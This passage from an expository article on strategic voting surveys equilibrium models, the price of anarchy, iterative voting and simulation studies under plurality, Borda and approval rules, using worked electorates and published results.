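The government and the Waaki ae Boou, a group of independents, agreed to swap preferences. They kept out Teburoro Tito, the popular opposition leader, and Tewareka Tentoa, who led another group of independents. Boanareke and Tinga both won places without any first-choice votes. Neither campaigned, and together they received less than 10 percent of the public vote. Teannaki became president.

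Judging from the totals, most members of the pact probably put the two weak candidates second and third and gave their partner's leader only the last point. This looks like burying, though the totals are not proof that any member misreported. A government member may honestly have preferred Boanareke to Tito. Strategic entry probably mattered too, since each group in the pact had put up a second candidate who could take a place from a serious rival. Unlike a mass electorate, the 41 politicians voting could make a deal. The pact's members successfully used weak candidates to limit the public's choice, rather than electing a dark horse by accident.

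Nauru, another Pacific state, has used a variant of the Borda count in general elections since 1971. Voters must rank every candidate. A first choice is worth one point, a second choice half a point, a third choice a third of a point, and so on. Reilly found no evidence of damaging strategic voting there, but cautions that there was little evidence of its absence either.

Burying is also less effective under Nauru's points. If all 99 voters in the earlier example lifted D to second place, D would get 49.5 points and each of the other three would get 52.25, so D would still lose. The absence of a known dark horse in Nauru is therefore weak evidence of how people would vote under an ordinary Borda count.

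Voters do not always bury a rival when they could. National coaches, captains and journalists voted for football's FIFA Ballon d'Or by naming three players in order for points, so a supporter of Lionel Messi could help him by leaving out his main rival. *Biases in Voting*, by Coupé, Gergaud and Noury, found that jurors favoured players from their own country or team, but that those who voted for Messi were more likely than others to vote for his rival too. Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo, who had far more at stake, also voted as captains, and Bleacher Report noted that in 2013 each left the other off his ballot.

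## Finding the outcomes on which strategic voters can settle

A voter's best ballot depends on how the others vote, and their best ballots depend on hers. Knowing which false ballots a rule rewards is therefore not enough to predict the winner, so game theorists look for equilibria. The basic kind, a Nash equilibrium, is a set of ballots in which no voter can gain by changing only her own. This condition rules out almost no election outcomes.

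### Why plain equilibrium is too weak

Elkind, Markakis and colleagues (2014) point out in *Equilibria of Plurality Voting* that under plurality with at least three voters, any candidate can win in an equilibrium where everybody votes for that candidate. In the electorate of 100, 40 voters rank A, B, C, another 35 rank C, B, A, and 25 rank B, C, A. Suppose there is also a fourth candidate, D, whom everybody ranks last. If all 100 vote for D, a voter who switches still leaves D with 99 votes, so D wins and nobody gains by switching.

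The price of anarchy measures how much a group loses in its worst equilibrium. The static version divides the total welfare of the best available outcome by the total welfare of the worst equilibrium, so a price of 1 means no loss. If D is worth nothing to anybody, the worst equilibrium has zero total welfare and the price is infinite.

This is poor evidence that strategic voting is dangerous, because nobody expects a hundred people to vote for a candidate they all dislike. Researchers have therefore added assumptions about voters, called refinements, to rule out implausible equilibria.

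### Undominated votes and a preference for truth

A vote is weakly dominated if some other vote never gives the voter a worse result and sometimes gives a better one. Under plurality, a vote for one's last choice is weakly dominated. If nobody casts weakly dominated votes, D gets no votes, so we can leave D out.

A, B and C can all still win. Truthful votes elect A by a lead of five, which no single voter can overturn. B or C wins instead if the other's supporters compromise by voting for it. When every second choice is worth 0.6, the price of anarchy is 1.75, which is B's total welfare of 70 divided by A's 40.

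Other voting rules have the same problem. *Sequential Elimination vs. Instantaneous Voting* (Bag, Sabourian and Winter, 2007) proves that under a broad class of single-ballot rules, undominated votes can form an equilibrium in which the Condorcet winner loses. The class includes Borda, approval voting, instant runoff and even minimax, which always elects the Condorcet winner when voters are truthful.

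For a rule that sometimes fails to elect the Condorcet winner on truthful ballots, the proof starts with an electorate where this happens and copies every voter the same number of times. The winner stays the same, but with enough copies no single ballot can change the result, so the truthful ballots are an equilibrium. For minimax, the proof uses a majority who all rank first the same candidate, who is not the Condorcet winner, and no member of that majority can get the Condorcet winner elected by changing their ballot alone.

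Another refinement assumes that voters slightly prefer to tell the truth. Elkind and colleagues define a truth-biased voter as one who gets a bonus for voting for their favourite, too small to outweigh any effect on who wins. *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* (Meir, Lev and Rosenschein, 2014) reviews two 2013 studies of such voters, by Thompson and colleagues and by Obraztsova and colleagues. It reports that truth bias greatly reduces the number of equilibria, sometimes to none, and eliminates those in which everyone votes for their last choice. But truthful votes remain an equilibrium whenever the winner leads by at least two votes.

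In the electorate of 100, truth bias therefore preserves A's victory. It also rules out B's 60 to 40 victory, because each of C's supporters sees that B would win without their help and goes back to voting for C. B can still win if just enough of them compromise. If A wins ties, exactly 16 of the 35 must vote for B, so that B beats A by 41 to 40 and each of the 16 is pivotal. It is hard to see how C's supporters would agree on which 16.

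Elkind and colleagues also study "lazy" voters, who prefer to stay at home when their vote makes no difference. In any equilibrium with an outright winner, exactly one of these voters votes. If the voters in the electorate of 100 are lazy, there is no equilibrium under any of the paper's three tie-breaking rules. A small change in what voters prefer when they cannot affect the result can therefore completely change the prediction.

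### Groups that act together

A's victory remains stable even when voters avoid dominated votes or slightly prefer to vote truthfully, because no single voter can overturn it. In a strong equilibrium, no group of voters can all benefit by changing their ballots together.

Under plurality, only the Condorcet winner can win in a strong equilibrium, where no group of voters can gain by changing their votes together. If a majority prefers another candidate to the winner, its members can elect that candidate by voting together. If everybody votes for the Condorcet winner, no majority prefers another candidate, and a smaller group cannot change the result. Murat Sertel and Remzi Sanver linked strong equilibria to a generalised notion of the Condorcet winner in 2004.

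In the electorate of 100, only B can win in a strong equilibrium, which lowers the price of anarchy to 1 if every second choice is worth 0.6. A's victory is not a strong equilibrium because the 60 voters who rank A last can all vote for B. It also fails the weaker test of coalition-proofness, which considers only agreements that no part of the group would then want to break. C's supporters would not want to break the agreement to vote for B, because doing so would let A win.

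Strong equilibrium assumes that large groups can find each other, agree on a candidate and trust one another to vote as agreed. A committee might manage this, but millions of voters could do it only through parties or public signals. When majority preferences form a cycle, there is no strong equilibrium, because some majority always prefers another candidate to the winner.

### Voting on the expected close race

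Voters who cannot make agreements can still read polls. Myerson and Weber (1993), in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, assume that voters have beliefs about which candidates are likely to be in a close race, and vote accordingly. Weber (1995), in *Approval Voting*, explains the decision rule. Let u(X) be the voter's utility if X wins, and let p(X,Y) be the probability that, if two candidates are nearly tied for first place, they are X and Y. The voter then gives each candidate a rating:

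R(X) = Σ p(X,Y) × [u(X) − u(Y)], summed over every rival Y.

An extra vote for X matters only if X is in a close race with some rival Y. It may then make X win instead of Y, which is worth u(X) − u(Y) to the voter. X's rating is the expected value to her of an extra vote for X, given how likely each close race is. Under plurality, she votes for the candidate with the highest rating. Under approval voting, she approves every candidate with a positive rating. Under the Borda count, she ranks the candidates in order of their ratings.

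In Weber's example, a voter values three candidates at 10, 5 and 0. She thinks a close race would be between the first and second with probability 0.7, the first and third with probability 0.2, and the second and third with probability 0.1. The first candidate's rating is 5.5, the second's is 0.7 × (5 − 10) + 0.1 × (5 − 0) = −3, and the third's is −2.5. Under Borda, she ranks the second candidate below the third because the second is the most likely to beat her favourite.

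Myerson and Weber define a voting equilibrium as a set of votes and beliefs in which everyone votes as the formula recommends and the totals justify the voters' beliefs about which race is close. They prove that at least one equilibrium always exists. The table applies this definition to plurality in the electorate of 100, where voters who expect a race between two candidates vote for the one they prefer.

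| Expected close race | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40 | 60 | 0 | B |
| B and C | 0 | 65 | 35 | B |
| A and C | 40 | 0 | 60 | C |

In every row, the two candidates voters took seriously finish first and second, so no voter has a reason to change their mind. In the last row, B gets no votes, although B would beat either rival in a pairwise vote.

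A can win only if B's and C's supporters fail to coordinate. Suppose second choices are worth 0.6 and voters think either B or C might be in a close race with A. If a close race between A and B seems about 1.7 times as likely as one between A and C, C's supporters are indifferent between voting for B and voting for C. If five of them vote for B, A wins with 40 votes to 30 each for B and C. Because B and C are tied, a close race between A and either of them remains plausible.

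This equilibrium is fragile. If one more of C's supporters switches, B moves ahead of C, a race between A and B looks more likely, and others have reason to switch too. In *Divided Majority and Information Aggregation*, Bouton, Castanheira and Llorente-Saguer (2012) cite work by Mark Fey showing that three-way plurality equilibria of this kind are unstable. They also find it odd that such an equilibrium requires supporters of the stronger majority candidate to split their votes.

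Roger Myerson later developed Poisson games, a model in which voters calculate the chances of close races from the expected vote totals. The number of voters is random and follows a Poisson distribution. *Voter Coordination in Elections* uses these games to compare approval voting with plurality. As the electorate grows, the probabilities of close races shrink exponentially, some much faster than others. If the electorate of 100 grew to about 1,000 truthful voters in the same proportions, a tie for first place between A and C would be millions of times as likely as one between A and B. B's supporters would then have an overwhelming reason to vote for C.

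Myatt (2007) models voters whose sources of information are imprecise, and predicts that only some of the trailing candidate's supporters will desert. He considers this consistent with election results, unlike models in which the trailing candidate loses all support. Meir and colleagues note that Myerson and Weber prove an equilibrium exists but do not show how voters would find it. They add that people are notoriously bad at estimating probabilities.

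### The divided majority

In 1970, the Democratic and liberal Republican candidates for a US Senate seat in New York split the liberal vote, and the Conservative won with 39 percent. Voting theorists call this the divided-majority problem. Most voters prefer either of two candidates to a third, but the third can win because those voters disagree about which of the two is better.

Myerson and Weber study an electorate in which 30 percent of voters value candidates X, Y and Z at 10, 9 and 0, another 30 percent value them at 9, 10 and 0, and the remaining 40 percent at 0, 0 and 10. Plurality voting has three equilibria here. The majority unites behind X in one and behind Y in another. In the third, everyone votes for their favourite and Z wins, although 60 percent of voters would much prefer either X or Y.

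Under the Borda count, all three candidates, X, Y and Z, get about the same number of points in equilibrium. Some majority voters rank their second choice below Z to help their favourite. They are indifferent about doing this only if they think a close race between X and Y is exactly 28 times as likely as a close race between Z and either of them. These votes give Z a chance of winning, so neither X nor Y is the only likely winner in any equilibrium.

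Approval voting does better because it has no equilibrium in which Z is the only likely winner. In two equilibria, the entire majority approves one of its two candidates, who beats Z by 60 percent to 40. In another, only one in three majority voters approves both X and Y, and all three candidates get about 40 percent, so Z can still win.

### Laslier's leader rule

In *The Leader Rule*, Laslier (2009) derives a simple strategy for approval voting in large electorates from voters' beliefs about which ties are most likely. A voter approves every candidate she prefers to the expected winner. She approves the expected winner only if she prefers that candidate to the expected runner-up.

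In *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, Laslier (2006) assumes that each vote has a small, independent chance of not being recorded. These errors could produce a tie even when one candidate has a clear lead. In a large electorate, a trailing candidate who ties for first place almost certainly ties with the leader, because a tie with anyone else would also require the leader to lose enough votes to fall behind them both. A voter deciding whether to approve a trailing candidate therefore needs to compare that candidate only with the leader.

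Suppose voters in the electorate of 100 expect B to win and A to come second. A's supporters approve only A, B's supporters only B, and C's supporters both C and B. B wins with 60 approvals and A comes second with 40, as the voters expected, while C gets 35.

If voters expect C to win instead, the 65 who prefer B to C all approve B. C gets at most 60 approvals, from the voters who prefer C to A, so expecting C to win makes C lose. Under plurality, C can win when voters expect it to, because B's supporters have to give up B to support C.

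Laslier proves that under approval voting, any equilibrium without ties elects the Condorcet winner, the candidate who would beat every rival in a pairwise vote. In such an equilibrium, every voter approves exactly one of the top two candidates, so fewer than half of voters approve the runner-up, and fewer still approve any other trailing candidate. Each trailing candidate's score is the share of voters who prefer that candidate to the leader, so the leader would beat each of them in a pairwise vote.

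This result depends on how voters think ties could arise. Laslier assumes that recording errors are independent. In Poisson games, voters are instead uncertain about who will turn out, which links the candidates' scores because a voter who stays home withholds all her approvals at once. Matías Núñez found Poisson games in which approval voting fails to elect a candidate whom a majority ranks first. De Sinopoli, Dutta and Laslier showed that even strict refinements of Nash equilibrium do not guarantee that approval voting elects the Condorcet winner.

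### A majority that is unsure

In the models so far, voters know what they want. *One Person Many Votes* (2008) instead assumes that new information can change which candidate a voter prefers. Members of a majority may disagree about X and Y only because they have different information about which is better.

Bouton, Castanheira and Llorente-Saguer (2013) model this situation in a revised version of *Divided Majority and Information Aggregation*. One of two candidates, X or Y, is better for every member of the majority, but nobody knows which. Each member receives a private signal, such as a news report, that is more likely to favour the better candidate. A minority always votes for Z.

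Suppose the majority has 60 members, the minority has 40, and each signal is right two times out of three. If majority voters follow their signals under plurality, the better of their two candidates can expect 40 votes and the other 20, so Z has a good chance of winning. If all 60 vote for X regardless of their signals, they defeat Z, but X may be the worse of the two.

Under approval voting, they can do both. If half of them approve both X and Y while the other half approve only the candidate their signal favours, the better of the two can expect 50 approvals, and the other and Z can expect 40 each. The double approvals help defeat Z without hiding the evidence about X and Y in the single approvals.

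Laurent Bouton and Micael Castanheira proved in 2012 that approval voting solves both problems in large electorates. There is only one equilibrium, in which the candidate who would be the Condorcet winner if everyone were fully informed has the largest expected vote share. For electorates of any size, Bouton and colleagues show that approval voting can give the majority strictly higher welfare than plurality, but they only conjecture that the equilibrium is unique.

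The 2012 proof requires a condition called doubt. Goertz and Maniquet give an example in which approval voting fails because many voters are certain that one of the possible situations cannot be true. Voters also need to share a goal. If majority voters have fixed preferences for X or Y, each camp is tempted to withhold its second approval so that its own candidate wins. They have much less to gain from withholding it if they only want the better candidate to win.

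Uncertainty also makes a split majority more stable under plurality. The three-way equilibrium was fragile when preferences were fixed, but when voters have private signals, Bouton and colleagues find a robust equilibrium in which votes depend on those signals. In that equilibrium, Z is the most likely winner if the minority is large enough, although the majority would do better to unite behind either of its candidates.

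### Eliminating one candidate at a time

Another approach is to have voters choose one candidate at a time over several rounds. In what Bag, Sabourian and Winter call weakest link voting, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out after each round, and everyone then votes again. If voters in the electorate of 100 are truthful, B drops out first with 25 votes, and C then beats A by 60 to 40.

Strategic voters start by thinking about the last round. B would beat either opponent there, but if B drops out first, C beats A. The first round therefore decides between B and C. The 65 voters who prefer B to C can do no better than vote for B, including A's 40 supporters, who know that A cannot win the final round. B gets at least 65 votes, survives the first round and wins the last.

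Bag and colleagues extend this reasoning to any number of candidates. Suppose the Condorcet winner always wins once a given number of candidates are left. With one more candidate, the Condorcet winner needs only to survive the next round. If eliminating the Condorcet winner would let another candidate win, a majority prefers to prevent that elimination, and their best way to do so is to vote for the Condorcet winner.

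The proof assumes that voters base their decisions on which candidates remain, not on how the others dropped out. If there is no Condorcet winner, the method still elects a member of the top cycle, the group of candidates who can each beat every other candidate directly or through a chain of majority victories.

Reasoning backward from the last round works only if voters cast a new ballot after each elimination. Instant runoff also eliminates candidates one at a time, but voters submit a single ranking and cannot respond to each elimination. In the electorate of 100, C wins under instant runoff if everyone is truthful, and no voter acting alone can save B, so C's victory is an equilibrium.

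Small changes to the procedure can break the guarantee. The exhaustive ballot works like weakest link voting, except that a candidate who wins a majority in any round is elected at once. This gives A's supporters a reason to vote for A in the first round, since a surprise majority would elect A. If everyone votes truthfully in that round, B drops out and C wins, and no single voter can prevent it. Bag and colleagues note that the exhaustive ballot is used to choose Olympic host cities, and they show that the guarantee also fails for a runoff that eliminates all but two candidates after the first round.

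Even without such changes, weakest link voting requires voters to know each other's preferences and reason backwards from the final round. Meir and colleagues observe that people typically fail at this kind of reasoning, so the result is more convincing for a small committee with a short list of options than for a national election.

### Which equilibrium comes about

The choice of refinement strongly affects how bad the worst equilibrium is. The table shows the static price of anarchy in the electorate of 100 when every second choice is worth 0.6.

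| Assumption | Possible winners | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, no votes for one's last choice | A, B, C | 1.75 |
| Plurality, slight preference for truth | A, B, C | 1.75 |
| Plurality, stable voting equilibria | B, C | 1.4 |
| Plurality, groups can act together | B | 1 |
| Approval voting, leader rule | B | 1 |
| Weakest link voting | B | 1 |

An assumption with a price of 1 does not always lead to the best outcome. If A's and C's supporters care little for B, B's victory gives voters a total of only 36, compared with 40 for A's and 50 for C's. The assumptions in the last three rows would then guarantee the lowest total, because they select B, the Condorcet winner, however strongly voters feel.

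Where several equilibria remain, the analysis does not determine which one will occur, because that depends on where voters' beliefs come from. A poll of first choices in the electorate of 100 shows A and C in front, which encourages B's supporters to vote for C. A poll of pairwise contests shows B beating both rivals, which encourages C's supporters to vote for B. Both polls report voters' preferences accurately, but they could lead to different winners.

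Weber notes that candidates therefore have reason to campaign on their chances of winning as well as on their merits. Laslier (2010), in *In Silico Voting Experiments*, observes that once plurality votes gather on two candidates, anyone except a Condorcet loser can win if enough voters expect the other leading candidate to be someone they would beat head-to-head. He left strategic plurality voting out of his computer simulations because the result would depend too much on the beliefs he gave the voters at the start.

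## Following voters who revise their votes one at a time

Iterative voting is a model in which nobody has to guess how the others will vote. Everyone casts a truthful vote and sees the totals, and then voters change their votes one at a time until nobody wants to. Meir, Polukarov and colleagues (2010), in *Convergence to Equilibria in Plurality Voting*, began the formal study of this process. It resembles a poll on Doodle, a website where people choose a meeting time and can come back later to change their answers. It runs as follows:

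1. Every voter announces a truthful vote, and the voting rule picks a provisional winner.
2. A voter who can get a better winner by changing only their own vote does so. If several changes would help, the voter makes the one that elects the option they like best. Game theorists call this a best reply.
3. The rule picks a new provisional winner, and another voter may respond.
4. Once no single voter can improve the result, the provisional winner becomes final.

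The final votes are a Nash equilibrium. Voters look only one step ahead, and act as if voting will stop right after their change.

Under plurality, voters begin revising only if a single vote can change the winner. In the electorate of 100, where 40 voters rank A, B, C, another 35 rank C, B, A, and 25 rank B, C, A, no voter revises because A leads by five votes.

### Nine voters and a three-way tie

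Kavner and Xia (2021), in *Strategic Behavior is Bliss*, give an example with nine voters and three options:

- 3 voters rank 1, 3, 2;
- 2 voters rank 2, 3, 1;
- 1 voter ranks 2, 1, 3;
- 3 voters rank 3, 2, 1.

Each option gets three truthful votes, and the tie-break favours the lowest number, so option 1 wins. If a first choice is worth 2 to every voter, a second choice 1 and a last choice 0, total welfare is 7 under option 1, 9 under option 2 and 11 under option 3. Option 1 also loses to both other options in pairwise votes, and option 3 is the Condorcet winner, beating option 1 by five to four and option 2 by six to three.

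The final result depends on who moves first. If one of option 3's supporters moves first, they switch to option 2, which then leads with four votes. No voter can then get a result they prefer by changing their own vote, so option 2 wins.

If one of the two voters who rank 2, 3, 1 moves first, they vote for option 3, which takes the lead with four votes. The voter who ranks 2, 1, 3 responds by voting for option 1. This ties options 1 and 3 at four votes each, and the tie-break makes option 1 the winner again. The other voter who ranks 2, 3, 1 then votes for option 3, which wins by five votes to four.

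Both outcomes have higher total welfare than option 1 and beat it in pairwise votes. But option 3's supporters lose by moving first, because they settle for their second choice when waiting could have given them their first. Voters who look only one step ahead do not notice this.

### When the revisions end

Under plurality, voters who start from truthful votes always stop revising eventually. Each best reply takes a vote from a losing option and gives it to the option that then wins. The previous winner keeps all its votes, so the new winner must have more votes, or the same number and an earlier place in the tie-breaking order. The winning total therefore never falls, and the voters can never return to an earlier set of votes.

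Meir and colleagues prove in their paper on local dominance that whenever a voter changes their vote, they switch to an option they rank lower. With m options, each voter can therefore change at most m − 1 times, so n voters make at most n(m − 1) changes. For 100 voters and three options, the maximum is 200 changes.

*Acyclic Games and Iterative Voting* (Meir, Polukarov and colleagues, 2016) shows that plurality with a fixed tie-breaking order settles even if the starting votes are not truthful, whatever order voters move in, as long as they switch only to options that win as a result. With random tie-breaking, some orders of moves may never end, but some sequence of improving changes always reaches an equilibrium. Kavner and Xia note that plurality can also fail to settle if some votes count for more than others or if several voters change at once.

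Few other rules are guaranteed to settle. Scoring rules give each option points according to its place on each ballot. In 2012, Lev and Rosenschein, and independently Reyhani and Wilson, found that plurality and veto are the only scoring rules that always settle. Under veto, each voter votes against one option, and the option with the fewest votes against it wins. Later research found that instant runoff and several Condorcet methods, including minimax, do not always settle either.

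Under the Borda count, two voters and four options are enough to keep the process going forever. Suppose the first voter ranks a, b, c, d, the second ranks b, c, a, d, and ties go to the earlier letter. Best replies from truthful ballots can lead into this cycle:

| First voter's ballot | Second voter's ballot | Points for a, b, c, d | Winner | Next to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, d, c, b | b, c, d, a | 3, 3, 3, 3 | a | second voter |
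| a, d, c, b | c, b, d, a | 3, 2, 4, 3 | c | first voter |
| a, d, b, c | c, b, d, a | 3, 3, 3, 3 | a | second voter |
| a, d, b, c | b, c, d, a | 3, 4, 2, 3 | b | first voter |

After the last row, the first voter returns to the ballot in the first row. The first voter always responds by burying the current winner, which lowers its score. The winning score can therefore fall, which never happens under plurality.

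### The dynamic price of anarchy

The static price of anarchy includes equilibria that voters might never reach. In 2013, Branzei and colleagues proposed a dynamic version, which counts only equilibria that best replies can reach from truthful votes. It uses the truthful winner as the benchmark. For a given set of preferences, the loss is:

welfare of the truthful winner − welfare of the worst winner that revision can reach.

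The additive dynamic price of anarchy is the largest loss that any set of preferences can produce. In the nine-voter example, the truthful winner is worth 7 and the worst winner that revision can reach is worth 9, so the loss is −2, which is a gain of 2.

Branzei and colleagues measured welfare by the points each option would get from truthful ballots. Under plurality, the final winner has at most one point fewer than the truthful winner, because an option can win only if it starts within one vote of the leader. For veto and Borda, they used the ratio of the truthful winner's points to the worst final winner's. With at least four options, the worst ratio grows at least in proportion to the number of options under veto, and to the number of voters under Borda. In 2024, Kavner and Xia summed up these results as "very good" for plurality, "not bad" for veto and "very bad" for Borda. These results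 limit the possible damage, but this measure could never show a benefit.

Plurality looks much worse if second choices also have value. Consider a different electorate of 100:

- 35 voters rank X, Z, Y;
- 35 voters rank Y, X, Z;
- 14 voters rank Z, X, Y;
- 16 voters rank Z, Y, X.

X and Y tie with 35 votes each, and the tie-break favours X. After voters revise their votes, Y wins by 50 votes to 49, because 51 voters prefer Y to X. But Y's original supporters all rank X second, while X's original supporters rank Y last. If first, second and last choices are worth 2, 1 and 0 points, total welfare falls from 119 to 86. With ten times as many voters in the same proportions, the loss would be ten times as large.

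Kavner and Xia (2021) prove that the worst-case loss under plurality grows in proportion to the number of voters. With n voters and m options, the loss is at least (s − t)(n/m − 2), where s is the value of a voter's second choice and t is the value of their last choice.

### Why a near-tie goes to the majority's choice

In this electorate, X's and Y's supporters have no reason to change their votes, so Z's supporters decide the result. One of the 16 who prefer Y to X switches to Y, which puts Y ahead. One of the 14 who prefer X to Y then switches to X, which restores the tie and makes X the winner again. The two groups alternate until all 14 have switched to X. A 15th voter then switches to Y, giving Y a lead that nobody can overturn.

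The winner is whichever of X and Y is preferred by more of the voters whose first choice is neither. Since X and Y start with equal numbers of first choices, that option also has the majority in a pairwise vote between them. Kavner and Xia prove that the pairwise winner is elected under plurality whenever exactly two options are close enough for one vote to elect either. If the pairwise vote is a tie, the tie-breaking order decides. Revision therefore works like a runoff that takes place only after a near-tie.

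The majority's choice can have lower total welfare than the alternative, as Y does, but its welfare is higher on average. Kavner and Xia assume that every voter is equally likely to hold any ranking. When two options tie, their supporters' preferences between them therefore cancel out on average. That leaves the preferences of the other voters, and revision selects the option most of them prefer.

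This produces a small average gain. With n voters, the chance of a two-way near-tie is proportional to 1/√n. When one occurs, the typical majority among the remaining voters is proportional to √n. Their product, the average total gain, therefore stays about the same however many people vote. Three-way ties can cause losses, but they are too rare to change the result in large electorates.

With three options worth 2, 1 and 0, the total comes to about a third of a point for the whole electorate:

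| Voters | Approximate chance of a two-way near-tie | Average gain for the whole electorate | Average gain per voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 0.34 | 0.0034 |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 0.34 | 0.000034 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.15% | 0.34 | 0.00000034 |

The gain is small even when revision changes the winner. With a million voters, the gain in those cases averages about 460 points, compared with a total of about a million for the winner under truthful voting. Kavner and Xia also simulated random elections with four options and between 100 and 1,000 voters, using 10 million sets of preferences for each electorate size. Average welfare rose only slightly, because in most elections no voter had a reason to change their vote.

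### When the average gain becomes a loss

Kavner and Xia's 2024 paper shows that the gain depends on how preferences are distributed. Suppose there are three options, and each voter ranks them 1, 2, 3 with probability p and 2, 3, 1 with the same probability, where p is between one third and one half. All other voters rank option 3 first and are equally likely to rank option 1 or option 2 second. In large electorates, revision still raises average welfare if the number of voters is odd. If the number is even, revision raises it when p is below 0.4 and lowers it when p is above 0.4.

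This odd result arises because gains and losses nearly cancel. Option 2 usually has higher welfare than option 1, because option 1's supporters rank option 2 second, while option 2's supporters rank option 1 last. When the two tie, the tie-break favours option 1, and revision may change the winner to option 2, producing a large gain. When option 2 leads by one vote, revision may change the winner to option 1, producing a large loss. The gain and the loss are about equally likely.

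The gains and losses do not cancel exactly, because option 3's supporters sometimes split evenly between options 1 and 2, which leaves the winner unchanged. With an even number of voters, such a split can happen only if options 1 and 2 tie, so it prevents some of the gains. With an odd number, it can happen only if option 2 leads by one vote, so it prevents some of the losses.

For even electorates, these missed gains must be weighed against the usual benefit of following the majority among option 3's supporters. As p rises, option 3 has fewer supporters, and even splits become more common. Once p passes 0.4, the missed gains exceed the benefit.

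No real electorate is likely to fit these assumptions, which exclude two of the six possible rankings. The result is still a good reason not to rely on the average gain in the 2021 paper, because a different distribution of preferences can turn it into a loss. Whether the effect is a gain or a loss, its total size stays roughly constant as the electorate grows, so the effect per person becomes negligible.

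Wilson (2013), in *Welfare implications of strategic voting*, simulated plurality, Borda, veto and a rule under which everyone votes for two options. Strategic voting slightly lowered average utility overall, and lowered it under every model of strategic behaviour he tried, including best replies in a fixed order. These were early results from unfinished work, and in some runs he took voters' utilities from the points the rule awards, which guarantees that truthful voting does best. Like Kavner and Xia, he found that most elections did not change at all. He concluded that strategic voting by individuals is probably unimportant.

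### Simpler ways of changing a vote

A best reply can require full knowledge of everyone's ballots and a lot of computation. In *Restricted Manipulation in Iterative Voting*, Grandi, Loreggia and colleagues (2013) tested simpler ways to change a ballot. Under M1, a voter whose first and second choices are both losing moves the second choice to the top of their ballot. Under M2, a voter considers the options above the current winner on their ballot and moves to the top the one they like best among those that would then win.

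Both M1 and M2 are forms of compromising and leave the current winner's place on the ballot unchanged, which rules out burying. Under M2, voting therefore always settles with scoring rules such as Borda, with minimax, and with Copeland's method, which counts each option's pairwise victories minus its defeats. Under M1, voting settles with every rule because each voter can use the move only once.

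Grandi and colleagues generated 10,000 random elections with five candidates, each with a Condorcet winner, and varied the number of voters from 20 to 100. Condorcet efficiency rose under most of the rules that do not always elect the Condorcet winner. M2 usually helped much more than M1, probably because M2 can help a candidate whom few voters rank second. Instant runoff already did well, and its efficiency rose above 95 percent with M2. Borda did not show the same improvement, and veto did not improve at all.

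These results apply to voters who compromise but do not bury. Under minimax, for example, the Condorcet winner wins on truthful ballots, and Grandi and colleagues prove that neither M1 nor M2 can change that. Burying can make the Condorcet winner lose, as Benham's example showed.

Plurality also did well when voters chose their favourite among the top two or three candidates. These voters switch even when their own vote cannot change the winner, so many of them can switch in a large electorate even without a near-tie. The argument that the effect per person vanishes therefore does not apply to them.

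Other simulations have had mixed results. Wilson reports that Thompson and colleagues found promising welfare results for plurality when voters slightly preferred to vote truthfully. Kavner and Xia describe a 2016 study by Tsang and Larson in which voters in a social network estimated the totals from their neighbours' votes. Welfare rose when voters had single-peaked preferences, meaning the options lie along a line and each voter prefers those closer to their own position. The size of the increase depended on how similar neighbours' preferences were.

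Researchers disagree about what such simulations show. Meir and colleagues (2016) cite simulations, including work by Koolyk and colleagues, suggesting that revision may improve welfare or Condorcet efficiency, but they add that these simulations usually assume voters follow rules of thumb. Kavner and Xia (2024), citing Thompson, Koolyk and others, call the experimental evidence on welfare inconclusive.

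### Voters who treat the totals as approximate

Voters who make best replies are assumed to know the exact totals. In the local-dominance model of Meir and colleagues, voters know only that the totals will be close to the published figures. They switch their votes if, given what they know, this could improve the result and could not make it worse.

This can change who wins in the electorate of 100. Suppose voters think each total may be wrong by up to five votes, and A wins ties. They then believe A has 35 to 45 votes, C has 30 to 40, and B has at most 30. B cannot win, but C might beat A, so B's supporters start voting for C. They stop after 16 have moved, when C leads A by 51 votes to 40 and would win even if both totals were off by five. If everyone had known the exact totals, A would have won.

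If voters think the totals may be wrong by ten votes, they think B might still win, so B's supporters stay with B and A wins again. A moderate amount of doubt therefore produces far more strategic voting than either exact knowledge or great uncertainty. When every second choice is worth 0.6, the group is better off with C than with A, but it would have been better off still with B.

*Plurality Voting under Uncertainty* (2014) proves that voters who follow this approach always reach an equilibrium, whatever their uncertainty and starting votes, even if groups of them change their votes together. *Convergence of Multi-Issue Iterative Voting under Uncertainty* (Kavner and colleagues, 2023) extends the model to votes on several issues. A voter whose preferences on each issue do not depend on the other issues never has a reason to change a truthful vote.

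### Everyone changing at once

People do not take turns reconsidering their votes after an opinion poll. In *Trembling toward Duverger*, Weigel, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026) let all voters respond to the same poll at once. Each voter assumes that every other voter has a tiny chance of voting differently from the poll, and focuses on the most likely ways their own vote could then matter. The race need not be close, since even an unlikely tie is enough to guide a voter's choice.

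Under plurality, voters usually stop changing their votes after one round. If everyone starts by voting truthfully and the top two candidates each lead all the others by at least four votes, everyone ends up voting for whichever of the two they prefer, and nobody wants to change again. With three candidates, a lead of two votes is enough. If the preferences of n voters are drawn independently from the same distribution, the chance that one round is not enough is at most proportional to 1/√n.

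The result is the same as a runoff between the two leaders in the poll, so a Condorcet loser can never win. In the electorate of 100, B's supporters all switch to C, who beats A by 60 votes to 40. But B is the Condorcet winner, and a Condorcet winner that starts in third place loses.

When second and third place are close, voters may respond to standings that have already changed. In one example, A has four votes, B three and C two. C's supporters switch to B, while B's supporters, who like A almost as much, switch to A because they think B is too weak. The next poll shows A with seven votes and B with two, both from C's original supporters. With C out of the running, B's original supporters return to B, who wins by five votes to four.

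In other cases, voters never stop changing their votes. Weigel and colleagues construct an election with six voters and three candidates in which the polls repeat every four rounds, and two of the candidates each take the sole lead at some point. Larger electorates can produce longer cycles. In one example with 27 voters, the polls repeat every five rounds. Approval voting can also cycle when all voters revise their votes at once, and Kloeckner (2020) proves in *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting* that small changes to the model do not necessarily remove such cycles.

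## Simulating large electorates with unreliable polls

Voters who respond to a published poll all see the same figures, but in a real campaign each voter forms their own impression of the race from polls, broadcasts and conversations with friends, and then votes once. Aki Lehtinen modelled such electorates in the simulations he used to defend strategic voting.

### A different poll for every voter

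Lehtinen (2008), in *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting*, simulated 2,001 voters choosing between three candidates, x, y and z. He ran 2,000 elections for each set of assumptions. Each election works as follows:

1. The computer gives every voter three random utilities between 0 and 1, so that all rankings are equally likely.
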